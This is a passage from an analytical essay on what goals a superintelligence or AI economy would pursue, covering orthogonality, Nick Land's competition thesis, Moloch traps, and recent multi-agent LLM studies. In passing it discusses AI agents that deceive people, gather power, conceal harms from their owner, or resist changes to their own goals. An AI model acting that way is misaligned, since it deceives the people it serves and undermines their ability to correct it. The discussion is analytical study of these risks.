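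Yudkowsky used chess to explain why some prediction is still possible. If he could always predict a champion-level program's moves, he could play as well as the program by making those moves himself. He can't play that well, so he can't predict all its moves, but he can be almost certain that it will beat him. Each move he fails to foresee is probably better than the one he expected, so his surprise gives him no reason to expect a different result.

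In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offered a short proof that a person cannot always predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent.

The proof rules out predicting every decision, but many individual decisions may be easy to predict. A beginner can foresee that a chess program will capture a queen that its opponent has carelessly left undefended. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict all its moves by running the copy, but they would be relying on the program's ability rather than their own.

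We can predict the result only if we know the chess program's goal and the program is much stronger than its opponent. If a programmer had secretly programmed it to lose as quickly as possible, betting on it would be a mistake, however well it could calculate. When two equally strong programs play, we can't predict the winner or the moves.

A superintelligent economy might have unknown final goals, and its strongest members might be evenly matched. We could then predict that some agent would take an obvious bargain within seconds, but not which agent. Bostrom's claim is similarly limited, since he expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent means but thinks it might do so by plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

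### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is right

Some philosophers think we could predict a superintelligence's final goals after all, because it would work out what is worth wanting. They assume that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and that reasoning can reveal which ones. A mind that could reason about everything else far better than we do should then discover moral truths, just as it would discover mathematical ones, and if it were fully rational, it would act on them.

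A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the argument more attractive. A man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will come on a Tuesday, which he never cares about. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that "Tuesday" is only a label, so he has made no factual mistake, but his preference still seems irrational. If ordinary people can see this by reflection, a superintelligence should notice when its own goals are equally arbitrary. It might then conclude that a goal such as counting sand is irrational too.

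To deceive people, such a machine might have to understand moral philosophy better than any philosopher does. It would also be strange if it never applied that understanding to its own goals.

The standard reply is that knowing what is right doesn't necessarily make anyone do it. It draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move us to act without some desire. A machine could understand perfectly that pain is bad and still have no desire to prevent it. It would then use that knowledge only to pursue its other goals.

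Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but less strongly than some other desire. Or a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability lets people grasp moral truths. Even if Parfit's man is irrational, he can plan his week perfectly well and get what he wants, so he might be extremely intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

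Armstrong thinks much of the moral argument's appeal comes from its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would adopt the same morality, but much less plausible that all extremely efficient programs would end up doing the same task. An AI that foresaw such a change in its goals would also have a reason to prevent it, since keeping one's goals is the convergent means that even Gallow accepts.

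These replies show that a superintelligence could understand morality and ignore it, but not how likely this is. If understanding morality motivates rational agents to act morally, and if AI developers produce general reasoners that examine and revise their own goals, some systems might become more moral as they became more intelligent. But this depends on several disputed assumptions, and the resulting morality might not give human interests as much weight as people would hope.

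*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues for a kind of convergence that doesn't depend on moral truths. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible but considers it a poor prediction for systems that descend from language models. One reason is that these systems learn from an enormous record of human thought, which could leave human values deep inside them. (The paper also cites experiments on trained models, which a later section covers.) The other reason is that complex systems tend to depend on cooperation. For example, cancer cells stop cooperating with the rest of the body and eventually destroy what keeps them alive. A system intelligent enough to foresee this kind of damage would have a strong reason to cooperate.

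The comparison with the body offers limited reassurance, because a body's cells cooperate with one another but the body as a whole still eats other animals. A group of AI agents might likewise cooperate closely with one another and treat everyone outside the group as a resource. Armstrong also notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if this no longer served its purpose. The argument for cooperation is strongest where agents need one another, as companies need suppliers and customers, so its value to people depends on how long the AI agents need people.

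Land also rejects orthogonality, but he expects competition to set the goals, and he doesn't expect them to be kind.

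## The view that competition decides the goals

The English philosopher Nick Land has argued since the 1990s that people are losing control of technology and the economy together. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that tech billionaires and far-right thinkers have since taken up his ideas. Bostrom holds that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, but Land thinks competition will eliminate every goal except becoming more capable.

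### Capitalism and AI as one process

In a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) claimed that capitalism and AI have a "teleological identity", meaning that they are heading for the same end. He said this question had guided him for twenty years. He had noticed that people who wanted to free markets from government and people who built self-organising machines kept using the same ideas. He also saw a likeness between those who want to protect people from AI and those who want to restrain markets.

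In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as a runaway feedback process. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". Some feedback keeps things stable. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold, so the temperature hardly changes. Trade and industry can instead amplify change. A mill that sells more cloth can buy better looms, and with better looms it can sell still more cloth.

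In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê puts the idea more systematically, and Land agrees with much of it. Lê argues that competition forces producers to spend most of their profits on better equipment instead of on themselves, so improving the equipment becomes an end in itself. Competition also shows which improvements are real, because the firms that made them have lower costs. AI that improves AI would go through the same cycle of investing and testing faster.

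It is easier to accept that capitalism and AI are alike than that they are one thing. Markets existed for centuries without AI, and a government could build AI in a state laboratory with tax money. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's idea of capital, concludes that he follows real tendencies in capitalism but contradicts himself about how far capital can break away from people. However, Land's prediction about goals doesn't require capitalism and AI to be identical, only that AI systems, or the companies that run them, compete.

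### Means that become ends

Land goes further than Omohundro and Bostrom. He claims, in a blog post that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that the convergent means, such as survival and resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence comes from evolution: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that every final goal nature has produced is an overgrown means to some other goal. For example, our ancestors needed sugar for energy, and now people eat cake for pleasure.

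Pollack finds this history plausible but rejects the conclusion. He writes that if no purpose stands above nature, he can choose whatever goals he likes, including loving his neighbour. He seems right that a goal's origin doesn't determine what the goal is now. Parental love may have spread because it helped genes survive, but learning this doesn't make adoptive parents love their child less.

Evolution has turned many means into ends, including curiosity, friendship, play and the taste for sugar. If the same thing happened to AI systems, we would expect them to have many final goals, unless something later removed all but one, as Land thinks competition would.

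### What competition can destroy

A less radical version of this argument comes from Scott Alexander, two years before his essay on the ascended economy. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes how competition can destroy something that every competitor values. (Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed their children.)

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm a dollar a month. If nobody does anything about the waste, they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, they all earn $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each of them could gain $299 by doing the same, but if they all do, they are back to earning nothing.

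In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such traps in Alexander's essay, including an auction in which people bid far more than a dollar to win one. In each, someone gains an advantage by giving up a shared value, and the others have to follow or lose.

Alexander thinks other values have survived so far partly because of physical limits. Even a cruel employer has to feed his workers and let them sleep, but he wouldn't have to do either for machines. Alexander doubts that a strict government could protect human values for long, since less restrained foreign rivals would outcompete it. He hopes instead for what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence that would promote human values and limit competition.

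*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he is too pessimistic, and that things look much better if people are 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the lake example, that small amount of concern for others isn't enough by itself. Suppose a farmer counts each dollar someone else loses as a loss of five cents to himself. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 farms a dollar each, which he counts as a loss of about $50, but he gains $299. The farmers could, however, each pay $5 a month for an inspector who fines anyone without a working filter $400. Everyone would then keep their filters on and earn $695. A little concern for others can therefore make a large difference if it leads people to pay for enforcement.

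Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection happens wherever things differ, pass on their features and spread at different rates, even if they have no genes. AI agents could meet all three conditions, because many companies build them, new versions inherit much from old ones, and customers drop the agents that perform badly. Hendrycks expects that the agents that spread will often be selfish and will deceive people or gather power when it benefits them.

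Suppose the cannery owner tries out two purchasing agents. One refuses cheap tin from a mine that poisons a river, while the other buys it and doesn't mention the river. If she compares only the prices they pay for tin, she will keep the second agent, and its maker will sell more copies, even if nobody wants an unscrupulous agent.

But people also bred gentle dogs from wolves by choosing which animals to keep. If the owner inspected the mines, or if her customers did, the honest agent might spread instead. The outcome depends on which features buyers can see and which they care about. (A later section covers experiments in which AI models compete for approval.)

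### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines selection acting on a whole economy. He assumes that engineers know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. He argues that even then, the programmers don't decide what the economy ends up pursuing.

His argument starts from retained earnings, the money a company keeps after it has paid its wages, taxes, owners and lenders and allowed for wear on its equipment. Companies rely heavily on this money to grow, so those that keep more of it should come to dominate, whatever anyone intended.

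Suppose the cannery sells $10 million worth of cans a year. It spends $6 million on materials, $2 million on wages, $500,000 on replacing worn-out machinery and $500,000 on tax, and pays its owners $600,000. That leaves $400,000 for growth. A rival replaces its staff with machines that cost $1 million a year and pays its owners nothing. If its sales and other costs are the same, it has $2 million for growth, five times as much.

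In the extreme case, wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Owners do no better, because a company that pays profits to households grows more slowly than one that belongs to another company or to nobody. Pueyo compares people who live on the profits of such companies to parasites, which persist in nature mainly by breeding quickly. In the end, companies would sell to one another only so that each could expand, which "would serve no purpose".

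This offers an answer to Alexander's doubt about the ascended economy, which was that there should be people at the end of any chain of owners. Pueyo thinks companies without such people would outcompete the others. But a company that will never pay its investors has trouble raising money. Charities and foundations also pay no dividends, and they haven't displaced ordinary companies.

Pueyo deliberately leaves political restraints out of his scenario to see where selection alone would lead. He doubts that moderate regulation would be enough to stop it. He would change what makes companies succeed, for instance by having customers and governments favour those with good social and environmental records. This is part of degrowth, a programme to stop treating economic growth as a goal. He leaves open whether the economy as a whole would grow as fast as possible if each company tried to maximise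 its own growth.

### How fast selection works

An example shows how much small differences in saving matter. Suppose every company earns a profit of 10 percent a year on what it owns. One kind of company reinvests 95 percent of its profit and grows by 9.5 percent a year, while the other reinvests 80 percent and grows by 8 percent. The first kind starts with a tenth of the economy.

| Years | Growth of the first kind relative to the second | Share of the economy held by the first kind |
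|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 200 | 16 | 64% |
| 300 | 63 | 87% |

After a century, the first kind has grown about four times as much as the second, because (1.095 ÷ 1.08)^100 is about 3.97. The first kind takes almost 160 years to make up half the economy. So selection of this strength eventually transforms the economy, but slowly by human standards.

Few human companies keep the same policy for that long, because new directors change it and heirs sell their shares. A company run by AI might keep its policy much longer. The process could also be much faster. If automated companies earned 10 percent a month, a hundred rounds would take a little over eight years.

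In his conversation with Lê, Land complains that governments treat capitalism as "a goose that lays the golden eggs" and spend the proceeds on other projects. In the example, companies that would otherwise reinvest 95 percent reinvest less because of taxes and public spending. Land considers this a waste, though people who rely on public pensions and hospitals would presumably disagree.

### What growth doesn't reveal

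Now suppose two companies each reinvest 95 percent. One wants to grow for its own sake, and the other is saving to build an enormous telescope in 200 years. Until then, they will grow at the same rate, and nobody could tell them apart by their accounts. We can predict from the table that the economy will fill with companies that save, but not what they are saving for. This is a serious problem for Land, because the argument from competition supports a prediction about behavior much better than one about final goals.

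Land's defenders could reply that the telescope company must eventually spend its money on telescopes, and that it will then stop growing and be replaced by companies that never spend. This reply holds for any goal with a fixed date. But a company that wanted as many telescopes as possible, however late they came, could keep saving for as long as that would let it build more of them later. Growth can't go on forever. When every mine has an owner and no better technology remains to discover, even a patient company would gain nothing by waiting and could start building.

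The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of this point in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument about board games such as Hex, in which players take turns to place stones and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could place one stone anywhere and then use that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then be guaranteed to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

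Christiano applies a similar idea to influence over the future. If a group with strange goals finds a good way to gain influence, another group with the same resources should be able to copy it. So if people whose AI systems serve them own 90 percent of the world's resources, they could invest as their rivals do and keep about that share. Competition would then leave the mix of final goals roughly unchanged.

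He treats this as an assumption and considers many ways it could fail. People need food and clean air, and machines don't. People may also be easier to threaten or manipulate, and less willing to wait. It may also be harder to build AI that serves people well than AI that pursues something easy to measure, such as profit. Each of these would give an advantage to AI systems with other goals, even if those systems didn't want growth for its own sake.

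### The cost of an odd goal

A defence of Land, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), tries to show why a superintelligence's final goal would affect how well it competes. It accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible but argues that real competition is unlikely to produce one. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less interested in paperclips. An agent that wants only to become more capable has neither disadvantage.

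How much this matters depends on the size of the cost. Suppose the paperclip agent and its rival would each reinvest 95 percent of their profit, but the paperclip agent spends 0.1 percent of its profit on looking after its goal instead. After a century, the rival is only about 1 percent larger, and it would take about 25,000 years to become ten times as large. If the cost is 5 percent of profit, the rival is 58 percent larger after a century. Nobody has measured this cost. The paperclip agent could also keep it low by putting off most of the hard questions about paperclips until it was ready to make them.

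The essay clearly states what would count against it. Bostrom's side would be favoured if AI models kept the exact targets of their training while their understanding of the world changed greatly, or if agents that pursued intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow, rigid goals.

The second of these might happen quite often, because thinking takes a lot of resources. A reader of the essay gave the example of ants, which are very successful without being clever. Huge numbers of simple programs that replicated quickly and copied useful tricks from one another might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That seems right about people and ants, but it shows only that intelligence can win when its advantages justify the resources it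 uses, which isn't always the case.

So Land's two goals, growth and intelligence, can conflict. If one of the companies that reinvest 95 percent of their profit began valuing thinking for its own sake, it might spend 15 percent of its profit on pure mathematics that never earns anything. It would then reinvest only 80 percent and fall behind the others, as the table shows. Under strong competition, companies would think exactly as much as was profitable, and a company that valued intelligence above everything else would lose to one that treated it as a tool.

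### Where competition loses its hold

Land himself accepts that the process depends on rivals and might stop without them. He tells Lê that capitalism began in northern Italy because the city-states couldn't agree on what they wanted. An engineer whose ideas one city disliked could take them to its neighbour, and a city that gained an advantage put pressure on the rest. He thinks the Chinese state, by contrast, was extremely good at preventing capitalism until foreign powers humiliated it. If China came to dominate the world, "with competition off", he expects it would contain capitalism again, a result he would dislike.

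A single superintelligence that had defeated all its rivals would be in a similar position. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to its case. It replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own copies. That is true, but the winner would need intelligence only as a means to its goal. If that goal were to make paperclips, no competitor would be left to replace it with a system that had a different one.

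Stable laws can also weaken selection without ending competition. If every company had to pay a fifth of its profit to the public, none could reinvest more than 80 percent, and the advantage shown in the table would disappear. Companies would still compete to make better cans. But the rule works only where governments can enforce it. A company in a country without the rule could still grow by 9.5 percent a year, so the laws would have to apply to most of the world economy or give the companies they cover some other advantage.

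Accurate copying could also limit selection, which needs differences to work on. A family firm's aims drift as founders retire and their children take over, but an AI agent could compare each new copy with the original and correct any change in its goals. If many agents with different goals all did this, competition could still favour some over others, but no new goals would appear. If every company used copies of one model with one goal, competition would have no differences in goals to select from. For now, there is plenty of variation, because developers release new models every few months and change each one partly to win customers.

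### Goals that change with understanding

Land also has an argument that doesn't rely on competition. It adapts an older thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, since we have nothing better than intelligence for deciding what to do. But Gandhi could instead look for a slower way to become wiser and check at each stage whether he still approved of the changes. Even so, the story makes it plausible that thinking can change what a mind wants.

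In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who has written at length about Land, proposed the obliqueness thesis, a position between his and Bostrom's. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. The name refers to how intelligence and goals would look on a graph. They would be at right angles if they were fully independent, and would lie along a single diagonal if every mind came to want the same thing as it grew more intelligent. Taylor places the truth at a slant between the two.

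One reason is that people express goals in terms of what they believe exists. A medieval physician might have the final goal of keeping everyone's four humours in balance. If he learned that the body doesn't contain four humours, he couldn't keep the same goal and pursue it with better information. He would have to decide what he had cared about all along, or what to care about now. But a woman who loves the sound of the cello can learn everything about strings and vibrating air without finding any reason to love it less.

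Taylor also draws on a mathematical model of reasoning called logical induction. In this model, a huge number of simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and the price of each bet serves as the probability that the statement is true. As the programs find more proofs, the prices of provable statements approach 1 and the prices of refutable ones approach 0. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the starting assumptions, so no proof will settle their prices. But those prices still change as the programs notice connections between statements, because programs can profit from prices that contradict one another. Taylor thinks reasoning changes some values in a similar way, without fully determining them.

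She guesses that the true angle is very close to Land's diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the guess measures. The physician's case shows why even a small difference from the diagonal could matter. We could predict that two superintelligent physicians would both give up on the humours. But one might try to prolong life as much as possible and the other to spare people pain, and they could disagree about every patient who was old and ill.

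## Whether groups of AI agents achieve more than their members

The gradual view needs groups of AI agents to do things that a single agent can't. Researchers have compared the two many times since 2025, and groups have sometimes won by a wide margin, but a win can have several causes. Suppose the cannery owner asks five agents to forecast the price of tin, and together they do better than one. They may have saved time by each reading different reports, or one may have known about mining and another about shipping. Or the five may have done better because they did five times as much thinking, in which case one agent allowed to think five times as much might have done just as well.

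### A market made of instructions

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small market of AI agents inspired by Hayek. All the agents are the same language model, but each has different written instructions on when to offer its services and what to do if chosen. At every step of a task, the agents that judge themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward from the task.

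Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 3 and a checker bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the calculator. The calculator receives 4 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, only the checker loses money. But a checker that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the calculator, so losses eventually reach agents that never see the final result.

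Agents also pay rent. The system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero and replaces it, often with a version whose instructions are meant to correct the mistake. It also makes altered copies of the richest agents. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, so the system tries it at least once.

This is less like Hayek's market than it sounds. An agent's bid never changes, so bids don't respond to scarcity the way the price of tin does. The market is also used only to train the group. For the final tests, Qi and colleagues freeze the population and switch off the payments, so the bids only determine whose turn it is.

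They tried it on five kinds of task:

| Task | Market of agents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, a rival self-improving system |
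| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Cost of moving data (lower is better) | 673 on average | 930, a rival self-improving system |

The market's lead on most of the listed tasks is impressive because its agents were deliberately limited. In the financial task, for instance, each could use only one of four tools, while the single agent could use all four. But the abstract's claim of a win in mathematics is based on the best run, and the average run scored eight points lower than the single agent.

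Some of the market's gain in this comparison may also come from practice rather than from being a group. The market practised on a series of problems and rewrote its instructions as it went, whereas the 51.9 percent is the published score of a model that had no such practice. The rival self-improving systems are a fairer test because they practise too. One reached 50 percent on the financial task, while the market reached 60 percent at the end of its main training run.

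Qi and colleagues also tested the market with parts removed. The average score on the financial task fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent without the auction, to 33.5 percent when they stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 percent when they stopped trying out replacements for failed ones. Selection among agents seems to have contributed much more to the score than bidding did.

A further result, from Qi and colleagues, bears on whether a single firm would beat a market of specialists. They added a generalist that had access to every tool and could have taken over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each. This is some evidence for specialisation, but the specialists were one model with different instructions, which is the kind of specialisation Genewein and colleagues describe as superficial.

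### One agent with the same budget

Comparing a group with a single agent that does the same total amount of thinking shows how much of the group's advantage comes from extra thinking. Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, measuring thinking in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. They used questions that require several facts in a row, such as finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain ship. A single agent got the whole token budget, while the agents in each of five kinds of group shared a budget of the same size. In some groups the agents debated, and in others they took different roles or passed partial answers down a line.

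With 500 tokens for thinking, the single agent answered 39.0 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the debaters, the best kind of group, answered 38.0 percent. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. At that budget, 100 tokens, the debaters answered 37 percent correctly and the single agent 29 percent, but neither had enough tokens for useful reasoning.

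With Google's Gemini models, the groups' advantage may have come from extra computation rather than teamwork. A single model answering in one call tended to end its visible reasoning well short of the budget, while a group made several calls and so produced more reasoning.

Tran and Kiela also offer a proof that a single agent should do at least as well as a group. Suppose an analyst reads a hundred pages about the tin trade and sends a colleague a one-page memo. The analyst could work out anything the colleague can work out from the memo, by reasoning from the same memo. So the memo can't lead to a better answer than the pages could. In the notation of information theory, if *C* is all the information the single agent has, *M* is a message made from *C*, and *Y* is the right answer, then I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

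The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agent makes perfect use of all hundred pages. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a group may then do better, because each member has less to keep track of. The proof also assumes that all the information starts in one place, which is never true for Hayek's traders. The analyst's hundred pages don't include a rival mine's geological surveys, so the proof does not show whether trading with the mine would help.

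### When more agents do worse

In the widest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with up to four agents in a team. They gave each team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps. In one design, the agents worked separately and a program joined up their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both.

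The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst team designs.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
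| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Overall, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents, but the results depended mostly on whether the work could be split. In the financial task, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget.

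Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. If so, groups would matter less as models improve, which would count against the gradual view. But the figure is unreliable, because they calculate it by dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In office work, the single agent succeeded far more than 45 percent of the time, and the debating team still did slightly better.

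The losses also matter less than they seem to, since nobody has to use a team where a team does badly. A company that always picked the best arrangement for each of the six tasks, whether a team or a single agent, would have an average success rate of 51 percent, compared with 46 percent if it always used one agent. That is a gain of about an eighth, and four fifths of it comes from the financial task. Kim and colleagues report that their formula picks the right arrangement for 87 percent of the cases they held back, so a company using it could get fairly close to that 51 percent.

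Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of agents in a group from one to eight. The agents were all copies of one model, given different invented personalities and expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the group's answer. With small models, accuracy only fell as the group grew, while with larger models it generally rose to a peak and then fell. In one test on abstract algebra, a group of two got 61 percent right, a group of four 73 percent and a group of eight 65 percent.

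These percentages are less precise than they look, because each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times. The rise from 61 to 73 percent is six more correct answers out of 51, and the fall afterwards is four fewer. The increase in reading is more certain. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the reading, because each agent reads everything said before it. Over three rounds, two agents read 15 earlier messages in total, four agents read 66, and eight read 276.

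Unlike Tran and Kiela, Li and colleagues did not hold computation fixed, so their larger groups used more computation, and their accuracy still declined. They also tested whether conversation length explained the decline by padding every conversation to the same length with filler text. Accuracy still rose and then fell, so they attribute the decline to the discussion itself, in which agents repeat one another and follow conflicting lines of reasoning. They cite a related experiment in which agents worked out the right answer and then went along with a wrong majority.

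The decline may not be inevitable. Li and colleagues also describe a system called MacNet, in which agents pass information only to nearby members of a network. As the group grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, its performance improved and then levelled off. Eight agents that all receive every message are a poor model of an economy, where a glassworks receives orders for glass and almost no other information.

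### The debate inside one model

Evans and his co-authors expect intelligence to grow through societies of agents partly because of what they found inside single models. Their study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), examines models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often reads like a conversation in which one voice proposes a solution, another doubts it and a third checks the arithmetic.

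That could be just a matter of style, so the researchers tested whether the conversation helps. They took models that had not yet learned to reason at length and rewarded them only for correct answers. The models began to argue with themselves more. The researchers also trained some models on examples written as dialogue and others on monologues, and the models trained on dialogue then improved faster.

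Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The experiment with dialogue and monologue does test cause and effect, since the researchers chose which examples each model saw, but it shows only that dialogue speeds up learning. A dialogue also tends to contain more doubting and checking than a monologue, so showing that the separate voices matter would require a comparison with a monologue in which a single voice doubts and checks itself just as often.

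A model that debates with itself also gets a second opinion without compressing its reasoning into a message for another agent. This may be one reason Tran and Kiela's single agents did so well.

### Hundreds of agents on one program

The experiments so far used a handful of agents for short tasks. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, has tried much larger groups. In July 2026 it described how these groups rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the tests or the internet. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, planner agents split the job into parts and worker agents wrote the code.

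Cursor compared an old and a new method of coordinating the agents, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, groups using the new method passed between 73 and 85 percent of a large hidden set of tests, while those using the old one passed between 11 and 77 percent. Cursor stopped one of the old groups within two hours. Its agents had submitted 68,000 changes to the code, about seventy times as many as the corresponding new group in the same period, and had run into more than 70,000 conflicts with one another's work. One file had 7,771 of these conflicts, involving 1,173 agents. Planners with no information about each other had also built three versions of the same component.

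The new system dealt with such problems much as an organisation would. Planners had to record their decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settled conflicts between workers, and reviewers with different viewpoints looked for mistakes. All the new groups eventually passed every test. In one pair of runs, both the old and new groups passed every test, but the old group's database took 64,305 lines of code and the new group's took 9,908.

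This is the best evidence so far for the claim by Tomašev and colleagues that better coordination could produce a jump in ability without better agents. It also supports their argument about cost. The job cost as little as $1,339 when a strong model did the planning and a cheap one did the work, while using one strong model for everything cost $10,565. But the group looks more like Coase's firm than Hayek's market, because it worked for one owner towards one goal, planners assigned the tasks, and no worker bid for anything.

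The experiment also doesn't show that a group was necessary, because Cursor compared groups only with other groups and reports no score for a single agent that did the whole job. Lin suspects that groups help mainly because a planner can keep track of the whole design while a worker concentrates on one detail, and less because they work in parallel. This fits the exception that Tran and Kiela allow for, in which a single agent has more information than it can use well. If Lin is right, the advantage of groups could shrink as models get better at handling long tasks.

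### Agents among the public

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a much larger group, and nobody assigns its members a common task. Evans and colleagues call it one of the "embryonic glimpses" of a future with billions of interacting minds. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, repeats a count of more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or roughly one in eight, were active in the first three weeks.

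We can't tell from either number whether the agents coordinated. People set these agents up and can tell them what to post, so a lively discussion may come more from the owners than from the agents. Even a spontaneous discussion wouldn't show that the group could do anything its members couldn't. Testing that would require a group to finish a task together, as the groups at Cursor did, and a single agent to attempt the same task with the same budget.

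Figures on business use have a similar weakness. Ruan, whose organisation is developing a blockchain for agents, cites a survey in which 35 percent of enterprises had adopted AI agents within two years and another 44 percent planned to. But an enterprise can adopt agents to sort its post and leave every decision to people, which is very far from Alexander's battery company, where programs run everything. Anthropic's experience is more informative, because Claude leads about a quarter of the research there, yet people still supervise it and their review of its code delays the work.

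### The distance from DeepMind's threshold

All of these studies test whether a group of agents beats one agent, but Genewein and colleagues' threshold requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts. For example, 20,000 experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, which the system would have to outdo in a year at most.

None of the experiments compares a group of agents with a human organisation of any size, so they give only a rough idea of how far away this is. Where Kim and colleagues found the largest gain, teams of agents reached a success rate of 63 percent on tasks meant for an entry-level financial analyst. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would surely score higher. Cursor's groups produced a working database in hours, but they were following a detailed manual for a program that already existed.

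Genewein and colleagues mention more impressive recent AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In a few fields, AI may already do in weeks what would take a large team years. But these are mostly fields in which a computer can check the result. The models were also very capable, so it is unclear how much of the success came from many agents working together and how much from the model they all shared.

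## What goals AI systems acquire from training and from markets

If most of the agents in an economy run on a few shared models, the economy's behavior will depend heavily on the goals those models acquired in training. One of Bostrom's three grounds for predicting a superintelligence's goals is design, which assumes that developers can give a system the goal they choose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't do this, because training a system towards a target doesn't determine the goals it ends up with.

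### Squirrels, sugar and thumbs-up

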